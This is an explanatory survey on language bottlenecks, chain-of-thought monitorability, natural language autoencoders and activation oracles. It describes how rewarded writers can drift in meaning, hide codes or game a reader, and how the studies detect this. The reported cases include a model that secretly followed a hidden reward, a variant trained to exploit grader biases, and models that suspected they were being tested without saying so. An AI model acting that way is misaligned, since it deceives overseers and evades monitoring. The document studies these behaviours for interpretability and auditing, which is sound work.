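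Espinosa Zarlenga is right that an incomplete list of concepts can make a strict bottleneck too inaccurate to use, and that extra information doesn't have to interfere with corrections. The safest place for that information is in separate units that the display marks as unnamed, so that the tests above still work on the named scores. CUB can support either side of the argument, depending on which labels are used. The species-wide labels are complete because they give each species its own pattern, but the workers' labels for individual photographs are far from complete.

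The two positions differ most on explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that if the list of concepts is incomplete, the concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions, even without leakage. They can't fully explain why the bird is a cardinal, but without leakage they do fully determine the model's answer, "cardinal". An auditor who must establish that a decision did not depend on some forbidden factor needs the concepts to fully determine the answer, but a user who only wants useful hints does not.

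### Checks to run, in order

The order matters because a failure at one step can make a later result misleading. For example, a model that bypasses its concepts can get a low leakage score.

1. Compare the training labels with what people see in individual examples. Then train a classifier on those true per-example concepts to find out roughly how much accuracy they support.
2. Freeze the model and fit a simple classifier to its displayed scores. If the model itself is much more accurate, look for a route around the concepts.
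3. Round the scores and repeat the fit, then compute the leakage of each concept. Also retrain the model with the concept labels shuffled among examples, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* does. Accuracy well above chance then can't come from the concepts' meaning. That work found strong leakage in Label-free CBM, whose label layer uses continuous scores.
4. Hide the evidence for each concept and compare the change in its score with the effect of hiding an unrelated area of the same size. Report the results by concept or body part, since an average can hide a proxy.
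5. Correct one concept at a time, in the order that users are likely to choose, and include some mistaken corrections. Count how many individual answers go from right to wrong at each step, as well as the average change.

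## Making free text the only route to the answer

A language bottleneck replaces a concept layer's fixed list of concepts with ordinary prose. One model, the writer, turns the input into a text, and a second model, the reader, must answer from that text alone. Papers usually call them the encoder and the decoder. The writer can mention anything it can put into words, and people can read everything that passes to the reader.

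An early version, *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (2018), replaced each photograph with a series of questions and answers about it. Compared with image features, the text was about 5% worse for labelling what a photograph contained and 10% better for finding similar images. L3 also used a sentence to produce its answers, but searched for a new sentence for every task. Later systems train the model that writes the text to produce a useful one at the first attempt.

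### Why the writer needs a reward

Ordinary training computes how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. This fails when the writer picks a word. Suppose the writer gives "red" a probability of 0.60 and "brown" 0.40, and picks the more likely word, "red". Raising "brown" to 0.41 leaves the text, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Once "brown" becomes more likely than "red", the pick changes and the loss jumps. Because the loss either stays flat or jumps, its slope doesn't show which way to adjust the parameters.

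Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024), in *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, avoid the jump by blending words during training. For each position they compute

softmax( (log p + random noise) / τ )

where p holds the probabilities of all the words in the vocabulary. The result might be 70% "red" and 30% "brown", and it changes smoothly with the parameters. They lower τ as training goes on, which brings each blend closer to a single word. The drawback is that the reader learns from mixtures that no real text contains.

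The more common solution treats the writer as an agent that earns a reward when the reader succeeds. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works as follows:

1. Sample several texts from the writer for the same input.
2. Give each text to the reader and record its reward r, such as the share of questions the reader gets right.
3. Compute each text's advantage, A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
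4. Raise the probability of the tokens in texts with a positive advantage, and lower it for texts with a negative one.

Suppose the writer summarises a student's arithmetic, and the reader predicts from the summary which of 20 new questions the student will get right. In this invented example, the mean reward is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.094.

| Summary | Predictions right | Reward | Advantage |
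|---|---|---|---|
| Generally good at arithmetic | 11 | 0.55 | −1.60 |
| Cannot divide | 14 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Cannot divide; struggles with negative numbers | 15 | 0.75 | +0.53 |
| Cannot divide; goes wrong with negative numbers and with 6 | 16 | 0.80 | +1.07 |

If all four summaries had earned the same reward, the writer would have learned nothing from this student. The advantage applies to the whole summary, so if the last one had included a false sentence that did not make these 20 predictions worse, training would have made that sentence more likely too.

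GRPO needs only the reader's answers, so it works even when the developer can't access the reader's parameters. A penalty usually keeps the writer close to the model it was before training.

### Summaries of what a student knows

Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, built such a system for education. The writer receives a student's past questions and answers. The reader receives the summary and a new question, and predicts whether the student will answer correctly. A single summary has to serve for every new question, so the writer can't tailor it to one of them. The general form of the reward is

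R = φ( accuracy on past answers, accuracy on new answers, length of the summary, rules about its content )

where φ is whatever way of combining the four the developer chooses. In the main training run, the reward was simply the reader's accuracy on 20 new questions.

Berthon and van der Schaar used three datasets. The synthetic one has 2,000 simulated students, each with a known set of mastered operations and systematic errors. The other two, Eedi and XES3G5M, contain data from 623 and 996 real students after filtering. They kept only answers given in one sitting, because the method assumes that a student's knowledge stays constant while the writer observes it.

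The 14 baselines were nine knowledge-tracing models, which predict a student's next answer from the sequence so far, and five cognitive-diagnosis models, most of which estimate proficiency as numbers. The table also includes direct prompting, in which the language model receives the full history instead of a summary.

| Method | Synthetic, % right | Eedi, % | XES3G5M in English, % |
|---|---|---|---|
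| Best baseline | 90 | 72 | 87 |
| GPT-5, full history | 87 | 71 | 81 |
| GPT-5 writes and reads | 87 | 68 | 76 |
| GPT-5 writes, trained Gemma 3 12B reads | – | 70 | 83 |
| Always predicting a correct answer | 55 | 68 | 85 |

The last row, calculated from the share of correct answers in each dataset, makes the real-data results less impressive. On XES3G5M, every language model did worse than a rule that ignores the student.

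AUC is more informative here. It is the probability that a model ranks a question the student got right above one the student got wrong, and guessing gives 0.5. With the trained reader, the system's AUC on Eedi was 0.73, compared with 0.67 for the best baseline. On XES3G5M it was 0.76, below two baselines at 0.81 and 0.80. Unlike the language models, the baselines had no access to the text of the questions.

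The estimated loss from the bottleneck also depends on whether performance is measured by accuracy or AUC. Berthon and van der Schaar report that accuracy typically stays within two percentage points of direct prompting and often exceeds it. For Gemma 3 27B on the synthetic students, accuracy rose from 62% with the full history to 78% with a summary, but AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.85. On the real datasets, the model's AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.09. The summary lost information about which questions the student would get right. Accuracy rose anyway, most likely because the summary corrected the model's bias towards one of the two answers. AUC isn't available for the GPT models, but longer summaries narrowed the accuracy gap for GPT-4o.

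### Misconceptions, and why writing is the hard part

Prose can express details that a list of scores can't. One simulated student had mastered everything except division, but made mistakes with negative numbers, with the number 6, and with carrying in addition. A cognitive-diagnosis model rated the student 0.59 on addition, 0.53 on subtraction, 0.76 on multiplication and 0.23 on division. The errors lowered these scores, but the scores didn't identify them. A trained writer's summary mentioned trouble with negative results and with multiplying "by 6 or 7". The summary is more useful to a teacher, although it wrongly included 7 and called subtraction a weakness, and it omitted the carrying error.

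Berthon and van der Schaar had GPT-5 compare summaries of 200 students with the truth about each student. GPT-5 also wrote the best summaries, which identified the most real misconceptions and invented the fewest, though it may have judged its own work leniently. Gemma's summaries identified more real misconceptions than GPT-4o's but also invented more.

Training with the reward raised the reader's accuracy, most of all for students with several misconceptions. For those with three or more, accuracy with a Gemma 3 12B writer rose from 74% to 82%, passing the 77% with GPT-4o. According to the judge, however, the rates of real and imaginary misconceptions did not change significantly. A reward for prediction improves a diagnosis only to the extent that the diagnosis affects the predictions. A separate run rewarded summaries for including the word "misconception", whether or not the misconception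 was real, and the share containing it quickly rose from under 80% to over 95%.

Reading was much easier than writing. Given a perfect description of each simulated student, GPT-4o predicted 98% of answers correctly, compared with about 81% from its own summaries. Pairing it with weaker models gave the same result:

| Weaker model | GPT-4o writes, weaker model reads, % | Weaker model writes, GPT-4o reads, % |
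|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1 | 76.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.5 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.5 | 64.9 |

A developer with one strong model should therefore use it as the writer.

Teachers can also add to the summary. When the researchers removed all questions about one operation from the history, accuracy was 74.9%. Adding one sentence on whether the student had mastered that operation raised accuracy to 79.1%. The researchers wrote that sentence from the student's known mastery, but a teacher could plausibly supply it from what they see in class.

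### Captions as the bottleneck

For images, Cagliyan and colleagues use a captioning model, Qwen3-VL-2B, without training it. The model writes five captions for each photograph, each with more randomness than the last to vary the wording. After species names are removed from the captions, the text classifier scores every species from each caption and averages the scores. The effect of relying on words varies with the subject. On dishes of food, the system beat all the image-based concept models in the comparison that reported a result (93.68%), but on flowers it did worse than all of them (84.23%).

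Cagliyan and colleagues found the phrases that matter by deleting one from a caption and measuring how far the score of the true species fell. They used these phrases in the edit that raised accuracy by 13.8 points on the hardest CUB species and by 12 to 13 points on flowers and everyday objects.

The edit depended on the true class and added phrases already known to push the classifier towards that class, whether or not the photograph showed the features described, so an increase was almost guaranteed. A fairer test would ask people who don't know the species to correct false statements in the captions, and would count how many right answers become wrong as well as how many wrong answers are fixed.

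Yamaguchi and Nishida's explanation bottleneck models do train the writer. When it was trained only to help the classifier, it described a flycatcher as "2222222222" and a lynx as "when when when". A second loss prevents this by keeping the text close to the caption the writer would have produced before this training. Accuracy on CUB was 80.99% with the second loss and 61.94% without it. On ImageNet the loss made little difference (67.83% with it, 66.58% without), because the classifier in the main design also receives image features.

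With that second route, the text is no longer the only way to the answer. When Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced every explanation with random tokens, the model still named 44.42% of the birds correctly, where guessing would get 0.5%. Human descriptions raised accuracy only to 82.21%. They also trained versions without the image route, and the results on ImageNet depended on the writer:

| Writer | Text only, % | Text and image, % |
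|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 18.26 | 67.83 |
| LLaVA 1.5 with LLaMA | 71.41 | 72.95 |
| LLaVA 1.6 with Vicuna | 73.73 | 74.42 |

With a capable captioning model, the image route adds little accuracy, so there is little reason to keep it in a system that people are supposed to inspect.

### Whether text can leak

Cagliyan and colleagues call their design "leakage-free" by construction because the classifier never receives pixels and can't influence the captions, which come from a fixed model. This rules out one kind of leakage, in which training on the final answer pushes extra information into the bottleneck. But Mahinpei and colleagues had already found leakage in concept scores that weren't trained for the final task.

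A captioning model that has learned about birds from the web may recognise a cardinal by its face and then write "red wings and a long red tail" because cardinals have them, even if a branch hides both. Removing the word "cardinal" doesn't prevent this. The caption would describe the species rather than what is visible in the photograph, like the concept scores that Saralajew and colleagues traced to birds' heads. Cagliyan and colleagues don't test for this, but a developer could do so by covering or recolouring the wings in a set of photographs and counting how often the captions still describe the species' usual wings.

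Word choice can also carry information. Eight choices between two synonyms, such as "has" or "shows", give 256 combinations, enough for a separate code for each of CUB's 200 species. Training a writer by reward encourages such a code, while a fixed captioning model gets no such training. Even ordinary human phrasing can give away an answer, as in the explanations that Camburu and colleagues collected, where phrases such as "just because" helped reveal the label.

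Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, so 150 tokens can hold about 2,500 bits. Fluent text holds less because many words are predictable. The most fluent captions in Yamaguchi and Nishida's tests had a perplexity of about 21 under GPT-2, an older language model. That amounts to log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits per token, and about 660 bits for 150 tokens. Both totals are far above the 7.6 bits needed to identify a CUB species and the 112 bits that a layer of rounded concept scores can hold.

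A paragraph can carry a lot of information, so its length alone can't prevent leakage. But it conveys some things poorly. In *The Latent Space*, a survey of models that compute with vectors instead of words, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that most tokens serve grammar and coherence, and that converting a continuous vector into words can lose fine detail. For example, a caption with room for thousands of bits may still lack a word for the exact curve of a petal.

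### When rewarded words change their meaning

Rewarding the reader's success doesn't require words to keep their ordinary meaning. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, study what happens when writer and reader learn together. Semantic drift is their term for using messages in ways that no longer match what the words mean to people.

In the simplest game that Jacob and colleagues analyze, an instructor sees a shape and sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes a button. Both earn a reward if the button is the right one for the shape. Let w be the probability that the instructor sends the correct message, and r the probability that the executor obeys it literally. Training changes w in proportion to r − ½ and r in proportion to w − ½. Suppose the executor starts with a fair grasp of English (r = 0.6) but the instructor is poor (w = 0.3).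 At first, r falls twice as fast as w rises, so the executor unlearns English faster than the instructor learns it. Once r drops below ½, w falls too. Both end at zero, where "push red" always means blue and the players always earn the reward. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever w + r starts below 1.

Jacob and colleagues counter drift by having several instructors, each with a different task, share one executor. If a second game swaps the correct buttons, the two instructors are equally poor at the start and pull the executor in opposite directions, so its understanding doesn't change while each instructor adapts to it. After that, both games reward the executor for keeping its meanings. They prove that this removes drift completely if the executor starts with r above ½ and the instructors start identical, though the proof covers only agents with one adjustable number each.

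Jacob and colleagues found that training on several versions of a strategy game reduced drift in the meaning of commands but did not eliminate it. One neural network, the instructor, chose among 500 commands written by people, and another, the executor, controlled an army. To test whether the commands had kept their meaning, the researchers paired each executor with an instructor trained only to imitate people. With this partner, an executor trained on one version of the game won 48.4% of its games, and one trained on three versions won 60.7%. The word for swordsman drifted most. Spearmen were slightly stronger in this game, so an executor that built spearmen when ordered to build swordsmen won more often. Every command remained perfect English, so readable messages don't prove that the words mean what they seem to.

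Freezing the reader is a simpler precaution, because a frozen reader can't adapt to new meanings. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small model for summaries that let a frozen model answer questions about a passage. They note that a writer may still learn to exploit the frozen reader's quirks. Without a limit on length, the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70%, moving towards plain copying. A length penalty instead produced telegraphic text without words such as "the" and "of". Penalising text to which the reader assigned low probability kept the sentences much more normal, since a string of bare content words is improbable.

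In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) met the same copying problem when they trained a model to summarise another model's unfinished reasoning. The reward was high when the frozen reader, given the summary, predicted the same next words as it would with the full text. The model could easily earn this reward by repeating the last few sentences, so they gave more weight to words that those sentences didn't help to predict. On a list of 64 multiplications, the reader got 82.2% right with trained summaries, 72.9% with untrained ones and 46.9% with no summarising. The trained summaries stated which problems were finished 90.0% of the time, up from 51.8%, so in this case the reward also made the text more informative to people.

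Berthon and van der Schaar also used a frozen reader, and GPT-5 rated their summaries as more accurate as training went on. This is some evidence against drift, since GPT-5 had no part in the training. The most direct check for drift is to have an outside model or a person read the text, and this should continue throughout training.

### Why a chain of thought is only a partial bottleneck

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The same model writes and reads this text, so the text is not the only route to the answer. While producing the answer, the model can still use the question and the activations it computed for every earlier token, which contain more information than the tokens themselves. The answer can therefore depend on computation that never appears in the text.

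In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how early two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, settle on an answer. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations partway through the reasoning, and compared them with a monitor given only the text. On MMLU, a test that relies largely on recall, the probes could identify the answer far earlier than the monitor. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with similar accuracy. Much of the text on easy questions is therefore unnecessary for reaching the answer, but the models seem to need most of it on hard ones. The text changed course almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift, so these changes did reflect something in the computation.

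The text can also drift from human language, because developers commonly reward only the final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that such a reward lets a model's language move arbitrarily far from human language, while training a model to imitate written examples keeps the distance finite. They tested three small models on school mathematics. Other models received part of a chain of thought, without the question, and had to guess the answer it was leading to. The answer was harder to guess from Llama's and Gemma's chains of thought after training by reward than after training on examples, even when the two versions were equally accurate. Qwen, which could already do much of the task, showed hardly any difference. Llama's and Gemma's chains of thought were also harder for separately reward-trained copies of the same model to follow,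 so each run had drifted in its own direction.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach, and they conclude that reasoning may have to become less readable as models improve. The proof does not fully support that conclusion, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that becomes more certain of the right answer than people are counts as drifting, even if its reasoning stays in plain English. They acknowledge this, but argue that if a model gave correct answers after humanlike wrong reasoning, its words would have changed meaning. That argument does not cover a model that reasons correctly in ordinary words where people usually fail. They have not yet tested the result in experiments.

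Text that people can't follow may still affect the answer. Jose (2025), cited by Sullivan and Koller, found that deleting the illegible parts of a chain of thought considerably reduced accuracy. A developer who needs a strict bottleneck can pass the finished reasoning to a separate model that receives neither the question nor the first model's activations. If accuracy drops sharply, either the original answers relied on something outside the text or the second model couldn't understand the text. Repeating the test with the question included helps to distinguish between these explanations, provided the second model can't solve the problem from the question alone.

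## Translating a model's activations into text and back

A model's answer can depend on activations that its chain of thought never mentions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) passes those activations through a language bottleneck. One network describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presented Anthropic's version. Chalnev independently developed a smaller one, described in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

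An NLA translates the representation of a trained model. The model's parameters stay frozen, so the NLA doesn't change how the model learned or how it answers. It may help people read the representation, but unlike a side objective or a concept layer, it can't bring the representation closer to human concepts.

### A verbalizer and a reconstructor

Both networks start as copies of the target, the model under study. They process an activation h, taken at a single token from a middle-to-late layer, as follows:

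1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. A scaled copy of h takes the place of one token in the prompt.
2. The verbalizer writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. It has no access to the text that the target was processing.
3. The reconstructor reads z and outputs a vector R(z). It keeps only the target's layers up to the one that h came from, plus a final linear step.

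The loss is the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², the squared distance between the original and the copy, with every activation scaled to length 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Suppose there are only two activations, each with two numbers. Their mean is (0.6, 0).

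| Activation | Squared distance from the mean | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.64 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0.64 | (0, −1) | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.64 | | 0.24 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.64, or about 0.63. A perfect reconstructor would score 1, one that always outputs the mean would score 0, and one that does worse than that would score below 0.

A fresh copy of the target produces nonsense when given a mid-layer activation in place of a word, because it has never processed such an input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what follows. For a history text that stopped at "Annals of the Jos", one listed feature was that the name had to be completed. They then train the verbalizer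 to produce Claude's list from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. Claude is given only the text, so its lists are guesses about what the activation contains.

The verbalizer and reconstructor are then trained together. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstructor can use its description to reproduce the original activation more closely (the public NLAs use GRPO for this). On the same batch, the reconstructor takes an ordinary training step to bring its output closer to the true activations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its warm start to limit semantic drift. The reconstruction loss itself doesn't favour readable text, and in some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE went up.

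The procedure takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, joint training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each description then takes hundreds of tokens to generate, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Evidence that the descriptions carry meaning

The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and joint training raised it to 0.6–0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. They also tested whether the descriptions had become more informative, using five settings in which they knew something the activation should contain. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they tested, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

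A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests show that the descriptions improve but not that they reveal anything new. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sets the harder task of recovering knowledge that a model can't or won't state when asked. In one test, the activations come from English essays by native speakers of nine different languages, and the description should reveal the writer's native language.

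Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes in the descriptions. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French preserves its meaning but destroys any code that depends on particular words. Shuffling its bullet points destroys any code that depends on their order. All three changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting contradictory claims or condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, as expected, because both remove information.

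This is good evidence that the verbalizer isn't hiding a code in its wording, but the content could still be a code. If the verbalizer wrote "a text about bees" whenever the activation concerned tax law, the French version would still be about bees, and the reconstructor could still recover tax law.

Editing a description tests whether its words correspond to anything the target uses. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference, Δ = R(edited) − R(original), to the target's activation at that point:

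new h = h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

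A vector built from the word "mouse" might make "mouse" more likely in any sentence. Another experiment avoids this problem: the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations and added the resulting vector, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. This is stronger evidence that the description captured something the model was using, because the edit didn't contain a particular answer. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up and apparently could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

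Both experiments changed only a few words, so they can't vouch for the rest of the description.

### Finding leads in an audit

A description that is only partly true can still help auditors if they can check the lead it gives. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

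In a more controlled test, an AI agent had to discover why a variant of Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The variant's makers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned the grading system's biases, but those from two-thirds of the way through did not, which is a reason to try several layers.

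Anthropic also uses NLAs to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Graders read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flag the transcript if any description treats the situation as an evaluation. They flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but under 1% of ordinary conversations. False alarms in just 0.3% of descriptions would flag about 14% of transcripts, so the low rate on ordinary conversations suggests that random false alarms don't explain the higher rates. The verbalizer could still describe a text as a test because of its topic, even if the target model hadn't recognized it as one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. When they made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same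 in every case.

### Most specific claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims about the input text from Opus 4.6's descriptions and judge whether each was accurate. Claims about the theme of the text were accurate 64% of the time, claims about named people or things 28%, and claims about details such as quotations 24%. The false claims were usually related to the text. For instance, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

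The rate of this confabulation stayed about the same during training, while the quality of the writing steadily declined. True claims are more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting them also tends to harm the reconstruction more, though this effect is too noisy to judge individual claims by. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming those themes by other methods. All of these accuracy figures concern claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Auditors care more about claims such as "the model suspects a trick", which they can't check this way.

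Chalnev's results help explain why a description can be inaccurate and still rebuild an activation. From descriptions of 1,000 activations, the reconstructor's output was closest to the right activation 95.7% of the time. But in one description, a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob became one about Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev also had GPT-5 answer yes-or-no questions from the descriptions, and compared its accuracy with that of simple probes trained on the activations.

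| Question | Probe, % correct | Description, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text about sports? | 94.2 | 91.5 |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5 | 50.7 |

The language result rose to 78.5% after training on text in several languages. On sums with two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the exact answer, although a probe could read the answer's first digit from the same layer every time. A probe is the better choice for someone who knows in advance what to look for.

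Chalnev concludes that the reward favours text that puts the reconstructor into a state similar to the target's, and guessing the surrounding text is an easy way to do that. The verbalizer can also do its own reasoning. For example, if it recovers an arithmetic problem from the activation, it may solve the problem and report an answer the target had not reached.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify the activation. A wrong description can identify it as well as a right one, just as a nickname can identify a person without describing them accurately. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately, and scores reconstructions from both the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer and an independent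 one. A private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor trained with it should raise that reconstructor's score more than the independent one's.

Other researchers tested public NLAs for three open models on mathematics problems and found them too imprecise to follow small differences. Across versions of a single problem in which only a price changed, all three NLAs reconstructed the activations less accurately than guessing the average activation would. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem statements, without access to the activations. The best of ten imitations gave reconstructions as good as those from the real description. Hints of a model's reasoning in NLA descriptions may therefore be guesses based on the problem.

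### An autoencoder that started with false statements

If the reconstruction loss rewards true descriptions, joint training should correct a bad warm start. Zhang and Turner tested this prediction in August 2026, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses their experiment. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's code and a fifth of its documents, and changed only the text that Claude wrote for the warm start.

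In one experiment, the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" was added to the end of every summary before the warm start. The verbalizer reliably repeated it after the warm start, but joint training removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up part of the description's 150-token limit without helping the reconstructor.

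Next, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, for example by comparing the structure of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. By the end, two descriptions in 1,000 contained the word, and they expressed no affection for the city. Joint training can evidently remove an opinion unrelated to the activation.

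For the third experiment, Claude wrote false statements related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in the descriptions of 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for claims that were partly true. Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because nobody knows for certain what the activation encodes.

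| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start, % | Plausible claims at the end, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's usual summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21 | 7.6 |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The NLA with the false warm start came to reconstruct activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Joint training also cut the ordinary NLA's share of plausible claims by almost two-thirds. A high FVE is therefore no evidence that a description is true, and any truth in it may come mostly from the warm start.

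Zhang and Turner propose two reasons. One is that a few true words may carry most of the information the reconstructor uses. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and the paragraph about the final token matters far more to the reconstruction than the others. An NLA whose warm start used only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. The other is that the false claims may form a code. Claude's falsehoods vary regularly with the text, so a reconstructor could learn which texts go with which falsehoods. The single-paragraph result favours the first reason, but both could be true. Swapping the false claims between texts on similar themes, while leaving the final paragraph unchanged, would show how much the reconstructor relies on those claims.

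The Carthage experiments are only partly reassuring, because they tested additions that had little or no connection to the text. A bias that varies with the text could survive joint training, since it would help the reconstructor tell activations apart. For instance, if Claude's warm-start summaries tended to call tense scenarios "contrived", the habit might persist, and auditors could mistake it for the target's own suspicion.

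Qwen2.5-7B is a small and dated model, and Zhang and Turner don't claim that their results hold for larger ones. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, at least on themes, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found no fall in accuracy during training. But they did not try a false start on a Claude model, which would be the most direct test of whether using a larger model solves the problem.

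### Training on questions with known answers

Supervised methods avoid relying on reconstruction by training on answers that researchers already have. An activation oracle is a language model that receives activations along with a question about them, such as "What is the secret word?" Anthropic describes training oracles on three kinds of data:

- questions about instructions the target had received, such as an order to act like a pirate
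- yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification tasks
- the text just before or after the token that the activation came from

The oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four auditing tasks. In one task, the target model gave hints about a secret word but had been trained never to say it. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original model, before the secret word was introduced, so their training carried over to the changed model.

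An oracle answers only the questions it is given, so it can miss something that an NLA might mention unprompted, such as Russian in an English conversation. The question can also suggest an answer. An oracle might combine several clues in an activation and conclude that the user is Irish, even though the target never made that inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by ten percentage points in either direction. They also found that turning NLA verbalizers into oracles worked better than starting from an untrained copy of the target, but training the model to reproduce the text before an activation took less compute and was often just as good.

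*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the public oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and made things up when asked for specifics. Many of their apparent successes came from reconstructing nearby text and paraphrasing it. Chalnev made a similar complaint about his own system. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest but significant improvements from training on questions that the oracle can't answer by reconstructing nearby text.

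### Training a model to explain its own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainer models on the results of experiments on a target model. The explainers predict which inputs activate a given direction in the target's activations, how the target's output changes when an activation is replaced with one from another input, and how it changes when part of the input is removed. The last two predictions are about causes, so if an explainer predicts that removing a hint would change the answer, anyone can check by removing it.

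The researchers expected a model to explain itself better than another model could. The table gives two scores for explanations of directions in Llama 3.1 8B. These directions were whole activations, which the explainers had not been trained on. The middle column gives a language model's rating of how well the explanation matches a reference description. The last column gives the correlation, multiplied by 100, between how strongly each token activates the direction and how strongly another model predicted it would from the explanation.

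| Explainer | Match with reference, out of 100 | Correlation on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, best version | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training direction | 58.5 | 38.9 |

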